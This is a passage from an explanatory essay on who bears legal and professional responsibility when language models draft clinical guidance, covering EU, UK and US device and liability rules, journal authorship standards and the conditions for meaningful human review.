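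One company has obtained clearance for what it calls the first medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods. The product helps manage insulin, but IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM medical device* reports that a physician defines all the dosing instructions and the software carries them out, which would mean the model never chooses a dose.

### European and British rules

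The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American fourth criterion. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so an outside body has to assess it. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the highest. A tool that recommended alteplase would probably be in class III. EU guidance does not count software that only stores, transmits or runs simple searches of documents as a medical device, so an app that displays the approved stroke pathway would probably not be one.

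The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including systems for triaging emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. As adopted in 2024, the Act counts medical devices among those products.

The new Product Liability Directive separately covers compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). Software, including cloud services and AI systems, counts as a product, but information such as an e-book does not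 (The Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026).

The woman's rights would therefore depend on how the wrong dose reached her doctor. If it came from a PDF, the directive would probably not cover the publisher. If the publisher's app had calculated the dose, the publisher would be a manufacturer and strictly liable for a defect. A chatbot's answer is harder to classify, because the chatbot is software but the sentence with the wrong dose looks like information.

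She could also claim against the developer of the model that drafted the PDF, arguing that a model that gives a dangerous dose is defective. The test is whether the model is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and the developer would answer that nobody is entitled to expect an unchecked draft to be right. If the model were found defective, the doctor's carelessness would not reduce the developer's liability to her.

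The directive gives claimants some help with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose documents, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise, as Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains. This gives developers a strong reason to keep logs. Hospitals also have reason to be careful about altering a tool, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market becomes its manufacturer in law. It is unclear whether this rule covers a hospital that adapts a model for its own staff.

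The directive also needs national laws to implement it, and by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted one, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Each country's own rules still govern claims based on fault, including most claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

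In the United Kingdom, strict liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Medical Protection says courts have held that software is not a product under the Act, though Mondaq's article on doctors and bots adds that the position is not entirely settled. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has proposed including software and AI. Its *Product liability* page says the consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The Legal 500 expects a final report in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

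The British device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decides whether software is a medical device based on its intended purpose. Under its guidance, decision support that applies automated reasoning, such as a dose calculator, is usually a device, while a digital copy of a paper document is unlikely to be one. In 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

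### Why medical journals refuse to list a model as an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, tells journals not to list chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. A chatbot cannot declare a conflict of interest, sign a copyright agreement or answer a reader's letter about a dose.

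The committee allows AI-assisted writing if the authors disclose it and take responsibility for the result. To qualify as an author, a person must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted it or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for it. Critical review can therefore take the place of drafting, but approving the final version is not enough on its own. By that standard, the reviewer of the stroke pathway would need to have helped decide what the evidence meant, as well as signing the pathway.

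### Whether a named approver is enough

Alister Martin, a Boston emergency physician, told Glauser that "an imperfect human system has accountability tied in", and asked where accountability would lie with an AI model. Some people argue that a person has to write the guidance because a model cannot be held to account, while others reply that it is enough for a person to approve it.

Legally, the reply is mostly right. All the duties described above still apply when a model produces the first draft. One of the AI Act's transparency rules makes the approver's role explicit. AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest must be disclosed as such, unless people have reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. The rule may not cover a pathway written for clinicians, but it shows that legislators have accepted editorial responsibility as a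 substitute for human drafting in at least one setting.

People want accountability to assign blame, but they also want someone who can explain a recommended dose and has a reason to get it right. The threat of blame makes reviewers more careful only if they have the time and information to check the guidance and the authority to reject it.

At a little over three hours each, tracing 100 pathways a year to their sources would take a hospital about 330 hours. A doctor who spends four hours a week on this for 46 weeks has 184 hours, enough for about 55 pathways. The doctor would have to skim the other 45 or leave them until the next year. Drafting pathways faster with a model makes this shortfall worse unless the hospital also pays for more checking.

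The reviewer also needs the source passage behind each dose and threshold, the version of the guideline it came from, and a list of the choices that the evidence did not settle. The FDA's recommendations for bedside software would make a reasonable checklist for drafts. Hashim Kareemi told Glauser that doctors have to be able to defend even a simple change of medication, which a reviewer cannot do with only the finished flowchart.

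It is hard to tell from a job title whether a reviewer has the authority to refuse a draft. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, although it does not list time separately. A record of refusals would be better evidence of authority than a title. If one draft in ten should be sent back, a careful reviewer has about a 0.5% chance of finding nothing to return in 50 drafts. A reviewer who has approved all 50 has probably either received unusually good drafts or not been free to refuse the bad ones. The authority also has to continue after publication. Emergency physicians have been advised not to deploy a tool that nobody is responsible for once it is in use. The same should apply to a pathway, because someone has to be able to withdraw it the night an error is found.

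Human authorship has one advantage, which is that someone who writes a pathway from the evidence has to find the sources and spend the time, and so meets two of the three conditions. An approver has the sources and the time only if the publisher or hospital provides them. But an author who copies a flowchart from a neighbouring hospital skips that work, and that author's signature is worth no more than a hurried approver's.

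Accountability is therefore a stronger argument for strict conditions on approval than for a ban on machine drafting. If a publisher gives its reviewer 20 minutes to check a stroke pathway with 40 instructions, the reviewer has 30 seconds for each. If the reviewer then approves a wrong alteplase dose, the publisher should answer for it before the reviewer does.
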